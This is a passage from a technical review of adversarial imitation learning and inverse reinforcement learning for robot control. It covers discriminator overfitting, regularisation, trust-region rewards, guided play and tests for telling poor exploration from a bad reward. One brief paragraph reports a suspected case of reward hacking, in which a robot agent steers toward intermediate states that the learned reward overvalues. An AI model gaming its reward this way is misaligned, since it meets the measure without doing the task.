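The experiment provides limited evidence about overtraining. A policy that varies its actions visits different states in each run, so even a correct reward would vary somewhat. Diwan and colleagues did not report how much another reward varied on the same runs, nor did they train a policy on the rewards that resulted from the pause. A full walking run takes 60 million samples, so all three pauses fall within its first sixth. The results show that an adversarial reward can be very noisy early in training, but not how much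 harm the extra discriminator training does.

A second measurement gave a more favourable result. Diwan and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to expert data and scored the results with AMP's discriminator. On average, the score fell as the data moved away from the expert, as it should. But at any one distance, the scores varied widely relative to their mean. An agent could still learn from this reward by averaging over many samples, but individual rewards are unreliable.

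### When expert and agent data do not overlap

Diwan and colleagues also repeated a test that Arjovsky and Bottou designed for image generators in 2017. They paused the walking policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator to separate the agent's data from the expert's. Its accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations. Its output for the agent's motions and its slope both dropped towards zero.

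Arjovsky and Bottou had proved that such a discriminator exists whenever the two sets of data do not overlap, or when both lie on thin surfaces in a larger space and those surfaces do not line up perfectly. The second condition is likely for robots. In these experiments, 105 numbers describe the humanoid's state, and walking produces only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

A discriminator that outputs 0.001 for everything the agent does gives it a constant reward, about 0.001 in GAIL's form and −6.9 in AIRL's. Call the constant $c$. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of each action in proportion to its reward, so the expected update in a state is

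$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\; c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. In a finite batch the terms do not cancel exactly, so the policy drifts at random. If the outputs differ slightly, those differences may reflect quirks of the network rather than better or worse behaviour.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a constant positive reward teaches the robot to stay up, and a constant negative one teaches it to fall quickly. Orsini and colleagues found evidence of this effect on the five of their ten tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer. GAIL's reward, which is always positive, did much better than the alternatives on these tasks. Its advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, a dummy state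 that continues a finished episode so that the discriminator can also score an early ending. A rising true return therefore does not prove that the discriminator is providing useful information.

Adversarial imitation still works in practice, and Diwan and colleagues call the reason an open question. They suggest that the changing data may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect. The update ratio probably matters too, because with one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator never gets 75 consecutive updates against the same policy.

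### A reward fitted in advance at many noise levels

NEAR, a method from Diwan and colleagues, replaces the discriminator with a reward fitted before the policy starts to train. Like the video-prediction reward, it is fitted without agent data and then frozen. But its training data also include points far from any demonstration, which the algorithm creates by adding random noise to the recordings.

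Let $x$ be a pair of successive expert states and $x'$ the same pair after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network outputs a number $e(x')$, called the energy, and training adjusts it so that

$$\nabla_{x'}\, e(x', \sigma) \approx \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side points from the noisy pair back to the original. Training on many such pairs makes the energy rise towards the demonstrations from all around them, and the policy receives this energy as reward. Diwan and colleagues reverse the sign convention used in physics, so likely states have high energy. They used 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. High levels give an untrained policy a slope to follow, and low levels concentrate the reward close to the expert's motion.

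During policy training, the algorithm moves to a lower noise level when the return has improved enough, and moves back if the return falls. The implementation uses a single network for all levels and divides its output by $\sigma$, so each step down multiplies the energy by about 1.17 without moving its peaks. This may be why fixing the noise level made little difference to walking and running, although it raised the error on a crane pose from 0.94 to 1.38.

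Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP in five runs per motion. The table gives the average distance between the agent's pose and the expert's, with the spread between runs.

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
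| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR matched AMP when there were many clips and did worse when there were few. Its movements were closer than AMP's to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions. NEAR's pose errors varied more between runs than AMP's on every motion except the spin kick, even though one would expect a fixed reward to make training more repeatable.

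Diwan and colleagues say the single-clip results were poor because it is difficult to model a whole distribution from so little data, whereas a discriminator only has to classify. They trained the energy network for 80,000 to 150,000 steps and did not report results for other training lengths, so overfitting could also have contributed.

They also describe a false peak where a policy can settle on locally optimal behaviour if the recordings contain the same movement in both directions. For example, a humanoid that rocks between two poses would earn a high reward for every step without making progress. NEAR's reward is frozen, so the peak remains throughout training.

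### Slowing the discriminator down

A less drastic remedy is to keep the discriminator but slow its learning. Orsini and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this. They chose settings at random, 57 of them in the first round, and scored each agent by its average true return over all of training, which favours settings that help agents learn quickly.

Discriminators with no regularisation inside the network worked best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. This held for the ordinary loss, the positive-unlabeled loss and a bonus that discourages confident outputs. Discriminators with dropout, weight decay, spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty were much less sensitive to the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate can act as a regulariser.

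The number of discriminator updates is hard to interpret without the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. A hundred updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ therefore change a discriminator about as much as one update at $10^{-4}$.

Their results suggest several practical choices:

- Use a single hidden layer, and draw the agent's data from as large a replay buffer as possible.
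- With dropout, remove about half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units at each update. With weight decay, use a coefficient around 10, far above the usual values.
- With human demonstrations, use a smaller discriminator and a lower learning rate, and leave the actions out of its input.

The advice on human demonstrations rests on just two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Some of these demonstrations lasted longer than the agent's fixed-length episodes, so a discriminator may always be able to distinguish the human from the agent.

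When Orsini and colleagues started from a policy pretrained with behavioural cloning, its performance usually fell quickly because the new discriminator and critic were still random. On the humanoid, mixing even one expert step into every 256 of the agent's own during policy training also hurt performance significantly. They suggest that an overfitted discriminator may give the expert's steps rewards that are too high.

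### Overfitting without a reward network

A method can also overfit when it has no separate reward network. ValueDICE and IQ-Learn both learn a critic's $Q$-function directly from demonstrations. Their reward exists only by implication, as

$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, point out that ValueDICE still trains its policy and its $Q$-function against each other. IQ-Learn avoids this contest because, in the maximum-entropy model, the best policy for a given $Q$ is already known: it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The algorithm therefore needs to fit only $Q$, by maximising

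$$\mathbb{E}_E\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big], \qquad \phi(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The first term raises the implied reward on the demonstrations, and the square in $\phi$ stops it from growing without limit. The second term lowers the value of the initial states $s_0$.

Garg and colleagues found that this second term led to overfitting, because the network adjusted its values in the starting states alone. Their remedy uses the fact that, for data from any policy, weighted by the discount factor,

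$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Along a trajectory, each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all the values cancel except the first. The left-hand side lets the algorithm compute the same quantity from all the states in the data. Garg and colleagues got the best results when half the data came from the expert and half from the agent.

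With one demonstration on HalfCheetah, GAIL reached an average return of 3,080, ValueDICE 3,836 and IQ-Learn 5,077, against the expert's 5,098. On the humanoid, ValueDICE reached 645 and IQ-Learn 5,227. These final scores do not show whether ValueDICE had done better earlier in training. Overfitting is only one possible reason why ValueDICE scored lower, since Garg and colleagues note that its gradient estimates are biased and that its adversarial updates may not converge.

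### A robot policy that learned too slowly

If a discriminator is too far ahead, one can also speed up the policy's training. In *TAD* (October 2026), Zhu and Wang found that changing the discriminator made almost no difference until they did this. They were distilling a robot policy, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student was OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In simulation, it put an object on a plate in 26.2% of attempts, compared with 93.8% for the teacher.

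TAD (Trajectory-only Adversarial Distillation) uses a fixed bank of 12,800 samples from the teacher. In its final form, the discriminator compares only the positions of the robot's eight joints. Zhu and Wang first tried several other configurations:

| Discriminator training | Discriminator accuracy | Student's success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 updates per step, input includes actions | Nearly 99.8% | 25.4% |
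| 8 updates per step, softened labels | 70–80% | About 26% |
| 20 updates per step, with some task reward added | Not reported | 26.6% |
| Joint positions only, with weight decay and data from the last four batches | About 78% | 26.2% |

None of these runs noticeably improved the student. Over 256 attempts, the number used in the main evaluations, the difference between 26.2% and 26.6% is a single attempt. The runs also do not isolate individual causes. The run with 20 updates received task reward as well, and the last run changed the input, the form of the reward and the regularisation together.

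All four runs used a low policy learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$, and the last used $2 \times 10^{-6}$. When Zhu and Wang raised the policy learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and kept the same discriminator recipe, success reached 68.8% after 150 training steps. Results from a separate method, which has no discriminator and scores the student's actions by their probability under the teacher, support the same explanation. That method also reached only 28.1% at the low learning rate, compared with 81.6% at the high one. Reusing each batch four times for policy updates between steps 150 and 300 brought TAD to 76.6%, with no new teacher data.

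These runs differed in training length, and Zhu and Wang did not repeat them with other random seeds. The evidence also comes from only one task and one student model. But an increase from 26% to 69% is far too large to be evaluation noise. It shows that a discriminator with about 78% accuracy can improve the policy substantially if the policy takes large enough steps.

A slow policy does not fully explain the first run, in which the discriminator was nearly perfect. The way TAD turns rewards into updates offers a further clue. It adds up the rewards of each attempt to get a return $R_i$, then compares attempts at the same task:

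$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average. The division removes the scale of the reward. Returns of 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0012 and 0.0013 produce almost the same $A_i$ as returns of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, ranging from −1.16 to 1.16. A saturated discriminator therefore does not make the policy stand still. If its tiny differences mean nothing, the policy takes ordinary-sized steps in arbitrary directions.

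Zhu and Wang tested the extreme case by replacing the discriminator's reward with random noise. The student's success rate fluctuated during training and peaked at 42%. These measurements were taken while the student chose its actions partly at random, whereas in the evaluations it always took its most probable action. Even in the successful run, the training success rate ranged from 41.8% to 77.0% after step 150.

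The control shows that a temporary peak in training success is not reliable evidence that an agent is learning from its reward. Someone who saw 42% success with a learned reward might have credited the discriminator. The control doesn't show that learned rewards are useless, because Zhu and Wang did not separately evaluate the policy trained on noise.

### What regularisation guarantees

Experiments like these show that regularisation often helps, but not how much data it saves. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a rate for an algorithm that regularises both the reward and the policy. The policy pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and the reward pays one for being large:

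$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\omega\,\mathbb{E}_E[r^2] + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^2]\Big).$$

The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between expert and agent data. For $\alpha = 2$ and $\omega = \tfrac12$, setting the derivative to zero at a single state-action pair gives the best reward

$$r^* = \frac{p_E - p_\pi}{p_E + p_\pi}.$$

In the toy task where the expert spends 80% of its time at X and the agent 20%, this reward is 0.6 at X and −0.6 at Y. If the expert's and agent's data do not overlap, it is 1 on all the expert's pairs and −1 on all the agent's, so the agent's rewards are still constant. The penalty limits how extreme the reward can get, whereas a discriminator's logits could grow without limit.

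With $N$ demonstrations and $K$ episodes of practice, Zhou and colleagues show that the remaining gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the gap thus takes about twice as much data of each kind, rather than the four times that many earlier guarantees require. The $1/N$ part comes from reusing the same demonstrations in every episode. More practice cannot remove it, but under this theorem more practice does not make it grow either.

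The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The class of possible rewards must be limited in complexity, and a network large enough to memorise the demonstrations may exceed that limit by enough to make the bound useless. The class of value functions must contain the exact result of every planning step, a condition called Bellman completeness. The strengths of both penalties must also stay fixed, because the bound grows without limit as either approaches zero.

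The gap in the theorem includes the penalties, so it differs from the ordinary imitation gap, which is the difference in true return between agent and expert. Zhou and colleagues say that their rate does not carry over to the ordinary gap. Earlier work proved that halving that gap can require four times as many demonstrations when experts vary their actions.

The algorithm also penalizes each update for moving the reward away from its previous values. The penalty grows with the number of episodes, so late in training one new episode can shift the reward only slightly.

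### Reward updates that match the policy's progress

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust each reward update to how far the policy has managed to move. Their method, TRIRL, still trains a discriminator, but it mixes the discriminator's logit $D$ into an existing reward instead of using it as the whole reward. Each round has four steps:

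1. Train the discriminator to separate expert data from the current policy's data.
2. Form a provisional reward $\tilde{r} = (1-\epsilon)\,r + \epsilon\beta D$, where $r$ is the old reward, $\epsilon$ the step size and $\beta$ a scaling factor.
3. Improve the policy on $\tilde{r}$, but keep it within a fixed distance of the old policy, called a trust region.
4. Recompute the reward with the smaller step $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly the trust region held the policy back.

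With an old reward of 1, a logit of −6.9, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the provisional reward is −2.16. If $\eta = 3$, the corrected step is 0.1 and the reward becomes 0.21. The discriminator's extreme output still lowers the reward, but much less than it would without the correction.

The correction has an exact justification in the maximum-entropy model. Holding the policy near its predecessor with strength $\eta$ has the same effect as training it freely on

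$$\frac{\tilde{r} + \eta \log \pi_{\text{old}}}{1+\eta}.$$

Because the old policy was the best one for the old reward, $\log \pi_{\text{old}}$ equals $r$ plus a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ on average over next states, which does not affect the best policy. Replacing it by $r$ gives

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}\Big)\, r + \frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}\,\beta D,$$

the corrected reward from step 4. So after every round, the policy is already the best one for its reward, and the reward never gets ahead of it. With exact density ratios, each round also brings the policy closer to the expert.

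Diwan and colleagues varied the number of discriminator updates per policy update from 0.1 to 20 on a simulated four-legged robot. TRIRL performed well at every ratio, even with a nearly perfect discriminator, while GAIL's results depended heavily on the ratio. This is the most direct test of a discriminator trained too far among the experiments discussed here, but it covers only one robot.

Across eight tasks with 20 runs each, on a scale where the expert scores 1, the aggregate scores were:

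| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| TRIRL | 0.79 |
| GAIL | 0.33 |
| LSIQ, a successor to IQ-Learn | 0.18 |
| AIRL | 0.17 |
| AMP | 0.12 |
| NEAR | 0.10 |

NEAR came last here, although the same researcher led both papers and NEAR had roughly matched AMP in the earlier one. Rankings of imitation methods evidently depend a lot on the tasks and tuning. The comparison within TRIRL is more informative. Versions that used past discriminators without the correction did poorly, as did GAIL with the same trust region, so the correction itself seems to matter.

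TRIRL's final reward is also more useful than AIRL's when frozen. On the four-legged robot, TRIRL scored 0.91 during the original training, and new policies trained from scratch on its frozen reward scored 0.63. With AIRL, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.10. On Hopper, AIRL scored higher than TRIRL during the original training, 0.68 against 0.49, but new policies trained on its frozen reward scored only 0.12, against 0.36 with TRIRL's.

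TRIRL uses more memory than GAIL, about 7.6 gigabytes against 1.1, mainly because it stores many past discriminators. Its theory also assumes that the logit estimates the density ratio correctly. A discriminator that recognises the expert by the colour of a gripper violates this assumption. TRIRL would then keep adding the mistake to the reward in small steps for as long as the colours differed. The experiments did not test this case, because they used joint readings and motion-capture data rather than camera images.

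## A block-stacking robot trapped although its discriminator is accurate

An agent can get stuck even when the discriminator always identifies the expert's behaviour correctly. In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) used Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an off-policy version of GAIL, to train a simulated robot arm to put a blue block on a green one. The arm learned to move its gripper to the green block and hover there, and never picked up the blue one. They attribute this to early failures that taught the arm to avoid the steps that lead to stacking.

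### Six states and three episodes

They illustrate this with a six-state task. The robot has just been reset in $s_1$. It has reached the blue block in $s_2$, grasped it in $s_3$ and lifted it in $s_4$. In $s_5$ the gripper is above the green block, whether or not it is holding the blue one, and in $s_6$ the robot has dropped the blue block. The action $a_{ij}$ leads from $s_i$ to $s_j$. An episode lasts five actions, with no discounting.

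The true reward is +1 for staying above the green block ($a_{55}$), −5 for going there directly from the start ($a_{15}$), and 0 for everything else. The agent never sees it. It has one demonstration and a perfect discriminator, which gives +1 to every state-action pair in the demonstration and −1 to every other pair. The agent then collects three episodes:

| Episode | Actions | Learned return | True return |
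|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $a_{12}, a_{23}, a_{34}, a_{45}, a_{55}$ | 5 | 1 |
| First | $a_{15}, a_{55}, a_{55}, a_{55}, a_{55}$ | 3 | −1 |
| Second | $a_{12}, a_{26}, a_{61}, a_{15}, a_{55}$ | −1 | −4 |
| Third | $a_{12}, a_{23}, a_{36}, a_{61}, a_{15}$ | −1 | −5 |

The learned reward ranks the expert first, the shortcut second and the two episodes with dropped blocks last. Its correlation with the true return over these four episodes is 0.99, so it measures quality well.

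The agent fails because of the values it derives from the discriminator. All $Q$ values start at zero. After the first episode, the shortcut $a_{15}$ has a value of 2.7, while the correct first step $a_{12}$ is still at 0. In the next two episodes the agent starts correctly but drops the block, and the values become 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for the correct step. A greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest value, therefore takes the shortcut and stays above the green block. Its true return is $-5 + 4 = -1$, compared with 1 for the expert.

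Ablett and colleagues describe the update as standard Q-learning, which values each step by the best action available afterwards. Their numbers fit a different rule, which uses the action that the agent actually took next. The agent has recorded $a_{55}$ five times, and another $a_{55}$ followed in three of them. Averaging over the recorded steps gives

$$Q(a_{55}) = 1 + \tfrac{3}{5}\,Q(a_{55}) = 2.5, \qquad Q(a_{15}) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.5 = 0.67,$$

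and the same procedure gives 0.17 for $a_{12}$. These are close to the printed values. Under standard Q-learning, $a_{12}$ would be worth about 2. The agent has never tried lifting the block, so that action still has its initial value of 0, and the rule would ignore the drop and send the agent back for another attempt. The trap thus depends on judging a good first step by the clumsy steps that followed it. The robot's critic does something similar, because it values each state by the action that the current policy would take there.

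Repeating the shortcut makes the trap harder to escape. By the same equations, after five more shortcut episodes the value of dropping a grasped block is 0.125, because a dropped block leads back to the start and from there to the shortcut. The value of lifting the block is 0, so to succeed the agent now has to choose the action it values less twice in one episode. If it picks one of two actions at random 10% of the time, it will do so in about one episode in 400. The simulated arm is far less likely to succeed this way, because it takes 20 actions per second and would have to reach, grip and lift by accident.

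### What the example leaves out

The discriminator in the example recognises demonstrated pairs perfectly, but it doesn't estimate the density ratio. The expert spends one step in five on $a_{55}$ and an agent on the shortcut spends four in five, so a discriminator that kept learning would lower the reward for hovering. The example freezes that reward at +1.

The robot's continued hovering is therefore a little puzzling, since its discriminator kept learning. One possible reason is that a lower reward for hovering does not indicate where the arm should go instead, and the arm has almost no experience of holding a block. The replay buffer also slows the correction, because the discriminator compares the expert's behaviour with all of the agent's past behaviour, not just its latest. Ablett and colleagues plotted the robot's policy and $Q$ values but not its discriminator's scores, so the reward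 has been shown to be accurate only in the six-state task. The trap may also not be permanent, since DAC's true return eventually began to rise on a harder task, inserting a block into a slot.

### Practising the parts of the task

The remedy, Learning from Guided Play, makes the agent practise simpler auxiliary tasks: opening and closing the gripper, reaching, lifting and moving a block. Each task has its own demonstrations, discriminator, critic and policy. During training,

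1. a scheduler picks a task several times per episode, and that task's policy controls the arm until the next pick,
2. all the experience goes into one shared replay buffer, and
3. every policy learns from that buffer, using its own discriminator's reward.

Half of the episodes follow short hand-written sequences, such as reach, lift, then stack. In the rest, the scheduler picks the main task half the time and a random auxiliary task otherwise. After training, only the main policy runs.

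In the six-state task, a suitable auxiliary task is "go right", with demonstrations of $a_{12}$, $a_{23}$ and $a_{34}$. Its discriminator gives −1 for staying above the green block, so the shortcut earns −5 over an episode and the auxiliary policy learns to lift the block instead. This leaves the main policy one action away from success.

Ablett and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with five random seeds each, and measured success over 50 test episodes at a time. Guided play matched the expert's success rate on stacking, on stacking after removing the green block from the blue one, and on insertion into a slot with less than a millimetre of tolerance. DAC and two versions of behavioural cloning did significantly worse on all three. On the fourth task, bringing a block to a marked zone, guided play fell slightly short of the expert, and cloning on that task alone matched it. DAC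 did very poorly on all four tasks.

DAC and guided play each had 6,000 expert pairs, but all of DAC's showed stacking and only 1,000 of guided play's did, so a shortage of demonstrations does not explain DAC's failure. A more telling experiment removed the scheduler from guided play, so that the agent only ever attempted to stack, though it still had the auxiliary demonstrations and learned the auxiliary policies. It did worse than every version that practised the other tasks, which suggests that the problem lay in the behaviour it collected rather than in what it was taught.

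Ablett and colleagues report that guided play takes about 32 hours to run 2 million steps on one graphics processor, compared with 12 for DAC. Guided play also requires someone to choose the auxiliary tasks and record demonstrations of each.

Ablett and colleagues trained the cloning baselines for as many updates as guided play. A version that stopped training once its error on held-out demonstrations no longer improved did much worse at stacking, so prediction error on expert data can be a poor guide to success at the task. This result concerns early stopping of a policy, with no learned reward involved.

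### When more exploration creates new peaks

A later method drops the learned reward and keeps the auxiliary tasks. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave the agent only examples of finished tasks, with a reward of 1 for those examples and 0 for everything the agent did. This method had no discriminator to overfit, but without auxiliary tasks the agent still struggled on the hardest tasks. With auxiliary tasks, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while the version without them learned neither.

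But the more varied experience also inflated the critic's estimates. In the block tasks, the robot succeeded less often as training went on. The critic gave some unfamiliar situations, such as gripping both blocks at once, a higher value than the finished task, and the policy steered the robot into them. These false peaks in $Q$ came from neither the demonstrations nor a learned reward. The researchers removed them by penalising any estimate above the average value of the success examples, since no situation should be worth more than the finished task.

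Adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance. The researchers suspect reward hacking, since the agent then earns as much for reaching an intermediate state in a demonstration as for reaching the final one. The same explanation fits the hovering arm, which suggests that the stacking reward was more at fault than the six-state example implies.

### One wrong leaf in a large tree

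Exploration can take a long time even for an agent that searches thoroughly. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. The expert always goes left, and only the leftmost leaf has a true reward. The learned reward is +1 at that leaf and, by mistake, at one other.

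A tree with 20 levels has $2^{20}$ leaves, about a million, and only two of them give any reward. An agent that ignores the demonstrations has to search most of the tree to find either one. If it finds the wrong leaf, the next update can lower that leaf's reward, but the new reward function may wrongly reward a different leaf, and the search starts again. The reward is wrong at only one leaf at a time, yet the agent spends most of its effort searching parts of the tree where the expert never goes.

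Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case the usual methods need a number of interactions that grows like $|\mathcal{A}|^T$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the length of an episode. Starting the agent in states from the demonstrations reduces this to a polynomial in $T$. In the tree, the agent can start one step above the expert's leaf and learn to go left there, then start one step higher, and so on. It compares two actions at each of the 20 levels and doesn't have to search the rest of the tree.

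But an agent that practises only from expert states may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, and the gap between its performance and the expert's can then grow with the square of the episode length. Swamy and colleagues therefore start some episodes from expert states and others from the ordinary starting states. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state.

### Expert samples in the replay buffer

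An easier way to use the demonstrations is to put them into the replay buffer, so that the critic learns about good states before the agent can reach them. In the six-state task, adding the expert's five steps to the three bad episodes lowers the value of the shortcut from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises the value of the correct step from 0.17 to 1.89, so the greedy policy now starts correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested this on four standard robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 16 demonstrations each. With expert samples in the buffer, the agents reached 90% of expert performance after 140, 299, 207 and 165 iterations of 5,000 steps. Without them, only one robot reached that level within the run, and it took 331 iterations instead of 299.

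*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) adds a second use of the same data. The critic computes its target for a demonstrated step using the expert's next action as well as the policy's, so it can still give the current state a high value if the policy would get the next move wrong. With both changes, agents reached 70% of expert performance about 2 to 3 times faster on three robots and 18 times faster on Hopper.

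Adding expert samples to the policy and critic updates does not always free a trapped agent. Ablett and colleagues included them in DAC's updates, but DAC failed at stacking with or without them. Orsini and colleagues found that even a small share of expert steps hurt training on the humanoid. The critic learns from the samples that a lifted block is valuable, but the policy still has to learn to grasp a block wherever it lies.

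Nor do expert samples remove the search in the tree. The agent knows that the left path is good but not that the others are bad, so it may still try them. Wu and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic critic, which gives low values to actions that do not appear in the data. In a separate set of runs, with about 64 demonstrations, they counted the iterations until an agent held 90% of expert performance for five iterations in a row:

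| Robot | Expert samples only | With a pessimistic critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 148 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 48 |
| Two-legged walker | 597 | 107 |
| Ant | 113 | 52 |

The table shows one pessimistic algorithm, conservative Q-learning. Two of the other three tested were slower than expert samples alone on HalfCheetah. The clearest gain came in a maze, where a four-legged robot reached 21% of expert performance with expert samples and 97% with the pessimistic critic. Pessimism should also keep a policy away from false peaks far from the data, although these experiments did not test that. Pessimism is less suitable when the agent cannot move as the expert did and needs a different route.

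*Learning from Guided Play* makes the agent explore more, while pessimism makes it explore less. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) aims for something in between. A separate policy explores inside a learned model of the environment, and the method checks whether the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from the states that policy reaches.

### Telling bad exploration from a bad reward

A hovering arm looks the same whether its reward overrates hovering or the arm never learned to grasp. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that judging a reward by the policy trained on it can make a good reward look bad if training fails, or hide a bad reward's faults if the policy never visits the states where they occur. *STARC* (2023) also raises the objection about failed training.

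Training on the true reward instead does not establish which cause is responsible. In Ablett and colleagues' 2024 experiments, an agent trained this way, with a reward only for success, failed completely at insertion and at unstacking and restacking, even with auxiliary tasks. Two other tests separate the causes better.

The first check is to score held-out trajectories of known quality with the learned reward. These should include good demonstrations and the agent's own failures and partial successes. For stacking, the trajectories would show the robot hovering with an empty gripper, dropping the block, lifting it without placing it, and stacking it. If hovering scores higher than a completed stack, the learned reward is wrong. With an adversarial method, the scores should come from the discriminator as it was when the agent got stuck, since a later version may differ.

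The second test is to train the policy from expert states on the same reward. It makes sense to start near the end of a demonstration and move the start earlier once the policy succeeds. If the policy can stack when it starts with a lifted block but not with a block on the table, it probably has trouble finding the grasp.

| Held-out scores | Training from expert states | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
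| Right order | Succeeds | Exploration |
| Right order | Fails | Policy training, or an error the held-out set missed |
| Wrong order | Succeeds | A reward that is sound near the expert but wrong elsewhere |
| Wrong order | Fails | The reward |

Neither test is enough alone. The tree could pass the first, because a thousand random trajectories through 20 levels have about a 0.1% chance of including the wrong leaf. The overfitted video reward, with its sharp maximum at lying still, could pass the second, because a robot that starts out running may have no reason to stop. Gleave and colleagues prove a related limit for their own measure of distance between rewards. Its guarantee about the resulting policy weakens in proportion to how much more often some transition occurs under that policy than in the test data.

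Ablett and colleagues do not report either test for the stacking arm, so exploration remains the most likely explanation of its failure but is unconfirmed. Both tests would be easy in their simulator. On a real robot, a person could put the blue block in the gripper to start an episode halfway through the task. Some tasks don't allow this. Wu and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can start a robot in the middle of a backflip.

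## Rewards that rank behaviour correctly and still fail to teach

Zhang and colleagues chose how long to train their video reward by checking how well it correlated with the true return. A reward can pass such a test and still be useless for training. In two imitation experiments, a learned reward ranked behaviour correctly, at least by the researchers' measure, but agents trained on it did badly.

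### A graph with one point per stage of training

An adversarial reward changes throughout training, so a single correlation measured at the end shows little about the rewards the agent received earlier. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (Freund, Sarafian and Kraus, 2023) proposes a test called the BC graph, after behavioural cloning, that tracks the reward from stage to stage.

They designed it for a reward that estimates the log density ratio with normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is a network that turns data into simple random noise through reversible steps, so it can compute the exact probability density it assigns to any data point. The obvious method fits one flow to the expert's data and another to the agent's, then subtracts their log densities. This requires each flow to estimate densities for data unlike its training data, which flows do poorly.

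Freund and colleagues instead coupled the flows by training them on a single objective. If $f_E$ and $f_\pi$ are the two flows' densities and $x = \log f_\pi - \log f_E$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[x] - \log \mathbb{E}_E[e^x].$$

The maximum lies at $x = \log(p_\pi/p_E) + C$, where $C$ can be any constant because adding it to $x$ changes both terms by the same amount. The reward is $-x$. The objective evaluates both flows on both datasets, so it constrains each flow on the other's data as well as its own.

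To draw a BC graph, one

1. trains a policy by behavioural cloning and records a trajectory every few updates, which gives a series of trajectories of rising quality,
2. trains the reward estimator as in a reinforcement learning run, but with these recordings in place of the agent's own experience, and saves a copy at each stage, and
3. has each copy score the trajectory from its own stage, then plots the score against the trajectory's true return.

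The test is quick because no agent has to learn from the reward. On HalfCheetah, the graph for independent flows had no upward trend, while the graph for coupled flows rose to expert level and then fell. Freund and colleagues consider the fall correct because some cloned policies earned more than the expert, which required them to behave differently from it. Even a perfect imitation reward therefore need not correlate perfectly with the true return.

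### A good graph and an agent that learned nothing

Freund and colleagues tested a version called RegularNet, which replaces the two flows with an ordinary neural network that outputs $x$ directly. Its BC graph on HalfCheetah was good, but agents trained on its reward failed completely. The table gives average scores over five seeds per robot, scaled so that the expert scores 1. All methods learned from a single demonstration.

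| Reward estimator | BC graph on HalfCheetah | Agent's score on HalfCheetah | Average over five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled flows | Rises to expert level, then falls | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Independent flows | No upward trend | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| RegularNet | Good | 0.00 | 0.20 |

RegularNet's failure was not bad luck with one run, since all five seeds finished at almost exactly zero.

Freund and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually fail if the graph has no upward trend, but that a rising graph does not mean it will succeed. They argue that if the graph of a fixed, continuous reward does not rise throughout, it either falls throughout or has a local maximum where an agent may stop short of the expert. A rising graph does not guarantee success because it covers only the behaviour that cloning passes through. An agent learning by trial and error passes through different behaviour,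 and training the estimator on that agent's data produces a different estimator.

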